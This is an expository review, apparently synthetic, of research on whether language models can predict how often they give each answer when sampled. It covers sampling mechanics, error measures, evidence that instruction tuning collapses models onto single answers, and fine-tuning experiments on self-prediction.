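# Whether Language Models Can Predict Their Own Output Distributions

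## Background: intended, forecast and actual answer frequencies

A large language model is a program that continues text, usually picking its words partly at random. When asked the same question many times, it gives several answers, each with some frequency. For example, if it is repeatedly asked to flip a coin, some share of its replies will be "heads", and that share need not be one half even when the prompt asks for a fair coin. The main questions are whether the model can forecast this share and, if so, whether it could use the forecast to bring its answers closer to the requested probabilities. Economists who test models in games, survey researchers and people who study machine introspection have measured parts of this, but they use different terms.

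### From a prompt to an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. The program then uses a random number generator outside the model to draw one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

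Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z(a) − z(b))/T). Suppose the logit for "heads" is 1.73 above the logit for "tails" and every other token has negligible probability. The model then answers heads 85% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 70% at 2, and 97% at 0.5. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token. No finite temperature makes the two answers equally likely or tails more likely than heads. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, either by keeping a fixed number of the most likely ones (top-k) or by keeping just enough of them to reach a set total probability (top-p). In *Do Language Models Mix?*, a study of models in simple games, Foster (2026) switched off both methods on locally run models to keep the full distribution.

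Different texts can express the same answer, as "Heads", "heads" and "The coin lands on heads" do. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, write this as π(x) = Σ P(y), where the sum covers every response y from which a parser extracts the outcome x. They put responses with no valid outcome in a separate category.

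The first token alone can therefore mislead. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that the actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of that token doesn't show which direction the model will choose.

The problem is worse when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the probability of an answer is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. If half of the runs reason their way to heads and half to tails, the model gives one answer a probability close to 1 at the end of any single run, even though the answers split evenly over many runs. For this reason, Gu and colleagues relied mainly on sampled outputs and read logits only with the reasoning mode off.

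Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read choice probabilities from the first token, which avoided repeated sampling. Their figures therefore describe only models that answer without reasoning first, and people may not use the models that way. They acknowledge that models which elaborate before answering can reach different conclusions.

### Mixed strategies and independent calls

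A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among options at random with set probabilities. A common reason to use one is that an opponent could exploit predictable choices. Gu and colleagues describe a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request, while an attacker studies its habits and attacks the server it inspects least. The attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the smallest of the four inspection probabilities. This reaches its minimum of 75% only when the agent inspects all four servers with equal probability.

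A human guard could keep a log and vary the rounds, but a model that works in independent calls has no record of its earlier choices. It receives the same prompt each time, with nothing in it to indicate which server is next, so it cannot take the servers in turn. Any spread across the calls has to come from the probabilities within each call.

Game theorists treat such situations as imperfect recall, in which the agent lacks information that it held at some other point. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a single agent that remembers everything never strictly needs to randomise, whereas an agent with imperfect recall may have to. They give an example with no opponent, a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, with each copy out of contact with the others for a day. Its operators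 want to learn what users like, but a fixed rule would show everyone the same content, so the operators would learn very little.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small problem that shows how much randomizing can help. Told as a driving story, the problem has three identical-looking junctions, and the driver cannot remember having passed any of them. The driver scores 10 for leaving at the third junction, 1 for never leaving and 0 for leaving earlier. Always continuing therefore scores 1, and always leaving scores 0. A driver who continues with probability c at each junction scores c³ + 10c²(1 − c) on average, which peaks at about 1.83 when c is near 0.74.

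The gain depends on a fresh draw at each junction. Textbooks use "mixed strategy" only for a single draw of a complete plan before the start, and call fresh draws at each decision a "behavioural strategy". The two are equivalent with perfect recall, but with imperfect recall each can reach outcomes that the other cannot, a point included in the preliminaries of *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010), a paper on quantum games. A driver who draws a whole plan at the start either always continues or always leaves, and so never averages more than 1. Independent calls to a model share no initial draw, so only fresh draws are possible. Work on language models still uses "mixed strategy" for this, which does no harm once the difference is clear.

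Foster distinguishes two ways a model can fail at such a task. It may choose the wrong probabilities, or it may choose the right ones but not produce them. To isolate the second failure, Foster gave models a task with no opponent or prizes, in which the prompt specified the probability of each option. Self-prediction is relevant to the second failure because a model that knew how its output departs from its plan could try to correct the difference.

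### Intended, forecast and actual

The *intended distribution* is the set of probabilities that the prompt asks for or that the model gives as its plan. The word "intended" implies nothing about inner intentions. The *actual distribution* is how often the model gives each answer over many independent calls with the same prompt and settings. It depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, so changing the temperature or the order of the options can alter it. The *self-forecast* is the model's statement of how often it will give each answer.

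Suppose, hypothetically, that a prompt asks a model for a fair coin flip, so the intended frequency of heads is 50%, but the model answers heads in 85% of a large number of calls. This figure is realistic. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 85% heads from OpenAI's GPT-4o in 200 calls. In a separate conversation, someone asks the model to forecast how often it will answer heads. A forecast of 50% repeats the intended frequency and misses the whole 35-point gap between the intended and actual frequencies. A forecast of 80% accounts for 30 of those 35 points, which is nearly the whole gap, at least on this one item, though forecasting it doesn't make the model's flips any fairer.

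"80%" would be badly wrong as a description of the *target*, though, and "50%" would be exactly right. The same reply can be right for one question and wrong for another, and the literature contains at least three questions that are easy to confuse.

Asking a model "What is the target?" tests whether it has understood a specification. Jang and colleagues specified 70% for option A and 30% for option B, then asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single call. It answered 70 and 30, which a model can do by reading the prompt.

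Asking a model how a population would answer tests its knowledge of people. In the same study, GPT-4o estimated how the public would respond to 100 opinion questions, and the researchers compared its estimates with Pew Research Center survey results. A good score is useful to anyone simulating a survey, but it gives no information about how GPT-4o itself would answer those questions.

Of these questions, only "How often will you answer X?" asks for a self-forecast, which has to be checked against the model's actual distribution. When a study reports that models "know" a distribution they cannot sample from, it is nearly always a target distribution or a population's distribution rather than the model's own.

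Statements of confidence can also be ambiguous. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked whether a model can summarise in words the whole range of answers it might give, and checked the summaries against 50 sampled answers per question. In their example, a question about the main city of France, the ideal reply puts Paris at 75% and mentions Toulouse and Marseille. A reader could take that 75% as the chance that Paris is correct, or as the share of replies that will name Paris. For factual questions, these can differ. A coin flip is a cleaner test because it has no correct answer.

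### The basic experiment

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for eliciting forecasts. The experimenter fixes a prompt and the sampling settings, then asks for the forecast in a separate context that contains none of the model's answers. Binder and colleagues quote the prompt inside a hypothetical ("Suppose you were asked the following") and ask for a property of the reply, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. Asking for the reply itself would make the task too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the quoted prompt.

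They also allow no written reasoning before the forecast. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) impose the same ban in *Me, Myself, and π* because a model that may write first can write out its answer and then report it, which takes no self-knowledge.

Researchers have obtained forecasts in percentages in two ways. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ask the model directly for a rate, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Binder and colleagues instead ask a hypothetical question about the model's answer 20 times at temperature 1 and use the frequencies of the replies as the forecast. In their example, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is therefore "a" in 70% of its answers, and a perfectly calibrated model would say "a" 70% of the time when asked what that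 character would be.

These two read-outs are not interchangeable. When a model answers "a" in 14 of 20 hypothetical runs, no single run outputs the figure 70%. The frequencies may show that information about the distribution is present somewhere in the computation, but they do not show that the model can report it. A model's plan to correct its own output would seem to need something closer to a report.

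The actual answers are each collected in a fresh conversation. An early study, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023), distinguished between independent draws from a fixed prompt and draws made with earlier outputs in the model's context. The second procedure measures something else, because a model that has just written "heads" four times can write "tails" to balance them.

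Pooling answers across different prompts can also be misleading. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, varying the letters that stood for the options and the order in which they appeared. If a model always picks the first-listed option, averaging over the versions will make it seem to choose each option half the time, even though it gives the same answer every time on any one version.

When the answer is a single token and the logits are available, token probabilities can replace repeated sampling. Renda and colleagues computed the probability of every candidate number this way, at temperature 1, and had to use open models because closed ones did not supply the logits. Access has since widened, but *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) warns that the logits commercial interfaces return are often unreliable.

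If a model reasons before it answers, its forecast has to account for where the reasoning will lead. Naphade and colleagues gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and averaged the option probabilities over ten runs with reasoning. They then had the models, without reasoning, predict their eventual choices and, separately, answer the dilemmas. These immediate answers serve as a baseline. If the predictions are no closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers are, the models may simply have answered the dilemmas instead of predicting their choices.

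Some replies fit no category, and how a study handles them can affect the results. Binder and colleagues drop a prompt if the model's actual reply is invalid, but count an invalid forecast as wrong, so a model cannot improve its score by declining the hard cases. The rule matters most for models without special training, which refused about half of the hypothetical questions. Renda and colleagues compute error only over valid replies and report the share of valid replies separately.

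### Measures of error

*Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. With two options, it is the difference between the percentages the distributions give to the same option, so 85% heads against 50% heads gives 0.35. TV ignores direction, so a model that overproduces heads scores the same as one that overproduces tails by the same amount. It also ignores how close two answers are. If the actual answer is always 42, forecasts of "always 43" and "always 97" both score 1.

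*Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) is Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the actual distribution and q is the forecast. It penalizes forecasts that assign zero probability to outcomes that then happen. The table shows both measures for three possible forecasts for the coin that lands heads 85% of the time.

| Forecast of heads | TV from actual | KL from actual |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.008 |
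| 100% | 0.15 | infinite |

The forecast of 100% is much better than the forecast of 50% by TV, but infinitely worse by KL because it gives tails zero probability. KL also changes if the two distributions are swapped, and it has no upper limit, so one overconfident forecast can dominate an average and hide good forecasts on other items. Naphade and colleagues use KL.

Binder and colleagues use an adapted form of *mean absolute deviation* (MAD). They sort the possible outcomes into bins by actual probability, compare the average actual probability in each bin with the average forecast, and average the absolute differences over the bins. Errors within a bin can cancel. For example, if two outcomes in the same bin each occur half the time and have forecasts of 20% and 80%, their average forecast is 50%, so the errors don't affect the score. Blandfort and Pawar report the simpler *mean absolute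 error*, which averages the absolute differences for individual items, so errors can't cancel. They also report the signed bias, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

Their main measure is *correlation across items*, which shows whether the forecast rises and falls with the actual rate from one situation to the next, but not how close the two are. Suppose three prompts produce heads 85%, 70% and 60% of the time, and the model forecasts 55%, 40% and 30%. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every forecast is 30 points too low. Such a model could identify which prompts bring out its bias most strongly, but if it relied on its forecasts to correct that bias, it would miscorrect on all of them. Conversely, if a model gives the same forecast for every item, the correlation is undefined, even if the errors are small.

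### Sampling noise and controls

Draws give only an estimate of an actual distribution. An observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of draws. At a true rate of 50%, that is about 0.11 with 20 draws and 0.035 with 200. In about one of every 24 batches of 20 flips, a fair coin lands on one side five times or fewer.

For the coin that lands heads 85% of the time, the standard error is 8 percentage points with 20 draws and 2.5 with 200. Twenty draws are enough to show that a forecast of 50% is wrong, but not to distinguish a forecast of 80% from a correct one. Even 200 draws are barely enough for that. Foster collected 480 replies per problem from the open models and 120 from the commercial ones, which give margins of error of about 4.5 and 9 percentage points at a true rate of 50%. A forecast estimated from repeated hypothetical answers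 also has sampling error. If the forecast and the actual frequency each come from 20 draws and both true rates are 50%, the difference between them has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

Noise also inflates TV, because absolute differences cannot cancel. A perfectly fair coin has an expected TV from its target of about 0.09 over 20 draws and 0.03 over 200. The effect grows with the number of possible answers. A perfect uniform generator of whole numbers from 1 to 100 would have an expected TV of about 0.27 over 200 draws. Arabi and colleagues therefore report "excess TV", which is TV minus the error expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. Blandfort and Pawar similarly estimate the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates, and they leave out cases where the behaviour is too noisy or too constant to rank.

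A model can forecast its answers accurately without self-knowledge, and three controls test for this. The simplest is to guess the most common answer every time. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, guessing "even" is right 80% of the time, whatever the sequence. In cross-prediction, a second model forecasts the first one's behaviour, ideally after training on records of it. The first model has *privileged access* only if it forecasts its own behaviour better than an equally informed second model does. The last control is to ask the model how often AI models in general would give the answer, because it may have learned from its training text that chatbots tend to say "heads" when asked to flip a coin, without having any information about how often it says "heads" itself.

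## How far actual answers depart from the intended probabilities

A model's forecast of its own answers is useful only where those answers depart from the probabilities the prompt requested. If a model answered heads half the time when asked to simulate a fair coin, it could forecast correctly by repeating the requested 50%. Most models in published tests are far from this, and many give the same answer almost every time.

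### One answer in place of a mixture

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o seven target distributions and made 200 independent calls for each at a temperature of 1. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model answered A every time. When the target was an even split between 1 and 5, with no 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1. Its answers varied most when the target was an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, but a single number still made up 94% of them. GPT-4o matched only the target that involved no randomness, which was to output 5 every time.

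GPT-4o appears to use the probabilities in the prompt only to find the more likely option, which it gives every time. When the researchers swapped the target to 30% A and 70% B, all 200 answers changed to B.

When a prompt asks for a uniform random pick, models favour particular options. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. It chose 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and G in 47% when asked for a letter. When the prompt forbade 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. This bias also affects longer outputs. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B began its "random" strings with the same eight characters in several separate trials.

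*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) computed the probability of every number directly for 18 families of open models, which removes sampling noise. The instruction-tuned models almost never returned the lowest or highest number in the range, and multiples of ten got at most 12% of the probability that a uniform distribution would give them. For numbers from 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format. For larger ranges the models disagreed, and no number was the most likely answer in more than 42% of the combinations. General knowledge of chatbots could therefore be enough to predict a "7", but it would be a poor guide to a model's most likely answer between 1 and 100.

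Gu and colleagues found similar failures in Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using 1,024 independent calls per target. They applied goodness-of-fit tests, which give the probability that a perfect sampler would deviate from the target at least as much as the model did. For four models and three targets (the digits 0 to 9, the continuous range from 0 to 1, and a bell curve), the largest probability was about 2 in 10⁴². These results show that the errors are real but not how large they are, because with so many draws the tests can detect even a fairly small bias.

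The order of the options also matters. When Gu and colleagues listed five moves as left, right, up, down and fire, the most frequent choice was "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, the most frequent choices were "left" and "right", which were now in the middle of the list, as "up" had been. The wording of the prompt matters too. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for a 0 or a 1 at 101 different probabilities. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the output frequencies differed from the requested probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. When it gave both probabilities, the average error fell to about 12 points, compared with about 3 for a perfect sampler with the same number of draws.

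Such a bias makes the model's choices easy to exploit in the server-patrol task, even though Gu and colleagues put the equal probabilities in the prompt. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never inspected A or D. An attacker who had watched these choices would succeed 99.9% of the time, against 75% if the model had followed its instructions. The figure was also 99.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker would succeed about 77% of the time even against a perfect sampler, because the attacker picks the least inspected server after seeing the counts, but this accounts for very little of the difference.

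### Where the error arises

The program samples correctly from probabilities that are already wrong. Arabi and colleagues calculated Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's exact answer probabilities for 27 targets with few possible outcomes and found a median total variation distance (TV) of 0.37 from the target. Truncation adds little error. In Ansari's models, discarding unlikely tokens with a top-p of 0.95 raised TV by a median of 0.035.

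Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of GPT-4o's two most likely answers. For the 70/30 target, the gap was 14.75 nats (natural-log units). At a temperature of 1, this means B has a chance of about 1 in 2.5 million, which is why it never appeared in 200 calls.

To produce 70/30, the temperature would have to satisfy

exp(14.75/T) = 0.7/0.3

which gives T = 14.75/ln(0.7/0.3) = 14.75/0.847 ≈ 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. The same calculation for the other targets gives very different answers.

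| Requested percentages | Actual percentages | Logit gap (nats) | Temperature that would fix the ratio of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 14.75 | 17.4 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 98 / 2 / 1 | 3.75 | 7.3 |
| 50 / 50 (numbers 1 and 5) | 100 / 0 | 9.21 | none |
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 10 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | over 16 | over 56 |

The gaps are consistent with the observed answers. For the three-way target, a gap of 3.75 nats makes the top answer about 43 times as likely as the runner-up, and the model gave the top answer in 98% of calls.

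No single temperature would suit all four targets, and no temperature can produce the even split. Very high temperatures also make the rest of the vocabulary more likely. At 17.4, a token whose logit is 20 nats below the top one is still about a third as likely as the top one, and a model has tens of thousands of tokens, so most replies would be gibberish. Gu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem at temperatures between 2.5 and 10. Many replies no longer contained a readable answer, and the rest still failed the tests.

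Without any mention of 70/30, GPT-4o already favored A over B, but by only 6.5 nats, or about 665 to 1. Asking for B 30% of the time widened the gap, making B thousands of times less likely than it was without the instruction.

Sometimes the logits rank the outcomes in the wrong order, which no change in temperature can correct. When Arabi and colleagues asked their small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, it gave "heads" a probability of 0.678.

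### The effect of instruction tuning

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers train it further on instructions and replies to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind most chatbots. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five targets, and the tuned versions were further from the targets on average. The mean TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, tuning improved Llama on the 70/30 target, where its TV fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The base models were also unreliable samplers, since all three missed both of the uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30.

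The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none, which weakens this comparison. So the researchers held the prompt fixed and changed only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They added the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model in steps. For Qwen2.5, the error rose at every step, from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it. Adding 125% of the difference, which goes beyond the released tuned model, raised the error to 0.52.

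The developers of OLMo-2 released it at every stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could follow the error as it grew:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Mean TV from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After fine-tuning on example replies | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between replies | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Additional training doesn't have this effect in general. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens of text other than instructions, and its error was 0.17, slightly below the original's 0.20.

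Ansari's exact probabilities also show that tuning made the choice of a random number less uniform, in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison. The most extreme case was Google's gemma-3-4b, whose TV from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966 for numbers up to 30. After tuning, it put almost all of its probability on 17. Gu and colleagues found a similar change in OLMo-3. The base model gave no digit more than a 14% chance, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a 69% chance.

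The reason tuning does this is less clear. Jang and colleagues suggest that training usually rewards each reply on its own, so the score doesn't reflect how often the model has already given that reply. If one reply scores even slightly better than the others, the best policy is to give it every time. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's error still more than doubled, though its developers describe its tuning as imitation of example replies, without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

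### Results on newer models

More recent models still depart from the intended probabilities. In November 2026, Foster reported results for Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. The prompts specified nine probabilities between 1% and 99%. When the two options had unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely one, and Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. Accurate sampling would have produced about 166 such replies.

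The average error was 16.8 percentage points for Haiku, 18.7 for Luna and 15.5 for Gemini. Always picking the likelier option, and splitting evenly when the two were equal, would give an average error of 15.4 points, so none of the models did better than a rule that ignores how much likelier one option is. When asked for 50%, Gemini chose the option named in the instruction 51% of the time, but only because two errors cancelled. It chose that option 35% of the time when it came first in the list and 67% when it came second.

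Reasoning increased the error for some models. The average error of Qwen3.8 rose from 9.1 points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. Foster's transcripts from a related game suggest a possible reason. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model worked out the correct mixture and then argued for one action. One reply included the phrase "But since I have to pick one". Each call does have to pick one action, but if every call reaches its pick by the same argument, the answers across calls no longer follow the mixture.

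Models vary a good deal. When Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls for a random number up to 100, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total. GPT-5.4 also gave both answers on the 70/30 target, choosing the likelier option 77% of the time in one run. It was still far off on other targets, with a total variation distance of 0.50 on one five-way target.

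*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested a much wider range of 448 sampling tasks, including shuffled lists, random computer programs and everyday scenarios such as the number of faulty parts in a batch. Each model gave 100 independent answers per task and failed only if a perfect sampler would match the true distribution that poorly less than once in 10,000 attempts. Even by this lenient standard, no model passed more than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, both below the far smaller Qwen-3.5-2B at 18%. Many of these tasks require the model to work out the distribution, so some failures may come from getting the distribution wrong rather than from sampling poorly.

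### Describing a target and predicting a miss

Models that fail at sampling often describe the target distribution very well. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o either to state the probabilities or to write a list of 20 outcomes in the right proportions. Both methods gave a mean TV of about 0.03, compared with 0.52 for single answers on the same five targets. The list method depends on having several entries, and TV rose to between 0.30 and 0.60 when the researchers asked for a list of one.

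A list with the right proportions is therefore not evidence that a model samples well. GPT-4o generated ten lists separately, and they came out in almost the same order, which would not happen if it were drawing each entry at random. In a separate project, *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined the token probabilities while models wrote long lists. Some models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, put about 90% or more on a single number at a typical step, although the target gave no number more than 20%. Their finished lists still had roughly the right proportions. This is possible because a model writing a list can balance each entry against the earlier ones, which it can't do across independent calls.

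Xiao and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could recognise a distribution that it failed to produce. They used Python to generate 100 coin flips at each of 11 biases, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then showed the model every set of flips paired with every bias, and asked whether the flips could have come from that bias. The model was good at rejecting the wrong biases. They then had it produce its own 100 flips for each bias and judge those too. Except at biases of 0 and 1, it often said that its flips did not match the intended bias, because it had produced too many 1s. The model could detect its own error when shown the flips, but this required only counting and comparing after the flips had been produced.

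Models do not always describe the intended distribution well. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues used could name the type of distribution and its parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets in five of six families, but the prompts supplied this information. When the model had to list outcomes with their probabilities for unfamiliar families, its tables had a median total variation distance (TV) of 0.71. Reading "a coin with probability 0.005" correctly is much easier than working out a table of probabilities. There is better evidence that stronger models understand the task. When Foster gave six models access to an external random number generator, their average errors fell to 3 points or less.

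These experiments show only that models know the intended probabilities. None of them asked a model how often it would give each answer, so they don't show whether a model knows its answers will depart from those probabilities. GPT-4o answered A every time when the target was 70/30, so a correct prediction would have been 100% A.

Some of the reasoning that Gu and colleagues published comes closer to self-description, but it is not encouraging. When asked for a random digit, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked 7, and its reasoning summary included the claim "There's no bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary described running an internal random number generator that produced a 3, but the model answered 8. Each summary covers a single run, and neither includes an estimate of how often a digit would come up. Both describe the choice as properly random, although Pro's digits failed that test and Flash belongs to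 a model family with the same bias.

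## Models fine-tuned to predict their own answers

None of the models in the sampling tests had been trained to predict their own answers. In October 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to do this, and much of the later research on self-prediction builds on their experiment or disputes what it shows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests that asked models hypothetical questions about themselves, in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 had some success without special training. Binder and colleagues added the training and a comparison with other models trained on the same answers.

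### Training on a model's own answers

The researchers collected a model's answers to ordinary prompts at a temperature of zero, then turned each answer into training examples. For example, if the model continued the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", the training question quoted the prompt and asked for the second character of the model's response, and the correct reply was "o". Other questions asked for the first word, whether the answer began with a vowel, whether a number was even, whether a multiple-choice answer was one of two named options, or whether the model had picked the more wealth-seeking option. Each question asked for a property of the answer because a model could give the answer itself just by responding to the quoted prompt.

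The model must answer without writing anything first, so it has to choose a country and find the second letter of its name in one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token.

The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples, with prompts from six sets: unfinished Wikipedia sentences, country sequences, colour sequences, science questions, dilemmas about wealth, and dilemmas about power. They tested it on six other sets, including animal sequences, story sentences and dilemmas about short-term gain, so it could not score well by remembering its answers to particular prompts.

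On these held-out sets, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Meta's Llama 70B improved from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Part of the improvement probably came from fewer refusals, because the untrained models refused often and each refusal counted as an error.

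The averages also combine easy and hard questions. After training, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time about whether its multiple-choice answer would be one of two named options, 50% of the time about the second character of its answer, and 9% of the time about the third word. On the third word, it did no better than always guessing the most common third word.

### Outside predictors with the same training

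Another model could learn from the same record of answers, so Binder and colleagues ran a cross-prediction control. They trained GPT-4o on Llama's answers, with the same number and mix of examples. GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, compared with Llama's 48.5% for itself, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately (36.6%) than GPT-4o predicted itself (49.4%). GPT-3.5, however, beat its outside predictors by only 0.8 percentage points on the held-out sets and had no advantage on the kinds of prompts that appeared in training.

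More training data did not close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama rose from about 31% with 1,000 examples to 35% with 10,000, and stayed there up to 30,000. The wording of the questions did not explain the gap either. The training questions had addressed the outside predictor as "you", though the answers were another model's. When the researchers changed "you" to "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy. Later critics have suggested other explanations for a model's advantage in predicting itself, including that models predict similar models best and each model is most similar to itself.

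### Forecasts of frequencies

These accuracy figures cover only a model's most likely answer. Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how often each of their answers would occur. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled 20 actual answers and 20 hypothetical predictions at a temperature of 1, then compared the two distributions.

In the earlier example, a model answers "cat", "bear" or "bat", and the second character is "a" 70% of the time. A training example from that prompt would contain only "a", the second character of the most likely answer. It would not show whether the model says "cat" 60% or 99% of the time. A model that had learned only to give the most likely property would predict "a" every time, which is 30 percentage points too often. To do better, it has to spread its predictions more widely on prompts where its answers vary more, even though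 the training data doesn't identify those prompts.

After fine-tuning, Llama predicted its own output distribution fairly well. When it predicted the second character of the next animal in a sequence, its mean absolute deviation (MAD) fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 after. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, had a MAD of 21.3. This suggests that the training data alone don't explain Llama's score. Training on single answers can teach a model some spread, because if the correct reply to similar prompts is "a" in some examples and "e" in others, the model will learn to divide its guesses between them. But GPT-4o trained on the same kind of data and did barely better than Llama had before training.

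The result does not hold equally for every property, as the MAD scores show:

| Target model and property | Target model before training | Outside predictor after training | Target model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: first word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama: second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama: answer among named options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama: ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
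| GPT-4o: first word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o: second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o: answer among named options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o: ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o was the best predictor of its own answers on all four properties, while Llama had a clear advantage in predicting its own answers on only two. On ethical stance, which covers questions such as whether the model would choose the more short-sighted option, training did not improve Llama's predictions about itself, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's choices better than Llama did.

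Binder and colleagues also found small errors for less common answers, with a MAD between 3.4 and 4.5 points in both models for the second and third most frequent second characters. They take this as a sign that the models account for alternatives as well as the most likely answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the second most frequent answer can't exceed 50% and the third can't exceed a third, which leaves less room for error. For the most frequent character, the error was 12.3 points for Llama and 22.1 for GPT-4o. To correct a biased coin, a model would need most of all to know how often it gives its most frequent answer, which GPT-4o predicted poorly.

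### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the trained models work by self-simulation. Given the quoted prompt "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first internally determine that it would continue with "Fuji", then extract the second letter, "u". In the animal example, the internal answer would be a weighted mixture of "cat", "bear" and "bat". "Cat" and "bat" both lead to "a", so about 70% of the predictions would be "a" even though the model had never trained on frequencies.

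This is speculation because the researchers did not examine the computation inside the models, but it fits the pattern of errors. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answer was 62% for the first word, 15% for the second and 9% for the third. A model normally writes the second word with the first already in its context, but here it would have to work out both in a single pass.

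A model that simulates itself would produce well-calibrated forecasts without knowing any frequencies. Similarly, someone with a machine that prints random whole numbers can reproduce the distribution of last digits by running it repeatedly and recording each last digit, without knowing how it works. To write down the distribution without running the machine, they would have to know something about it. Each of Llama's 20 hypothetical runs is like one run of the machine. Llama's score of 8.7 is therefore good evidence that its predictions vary in the same way as its answers, but not that it could state a rate.

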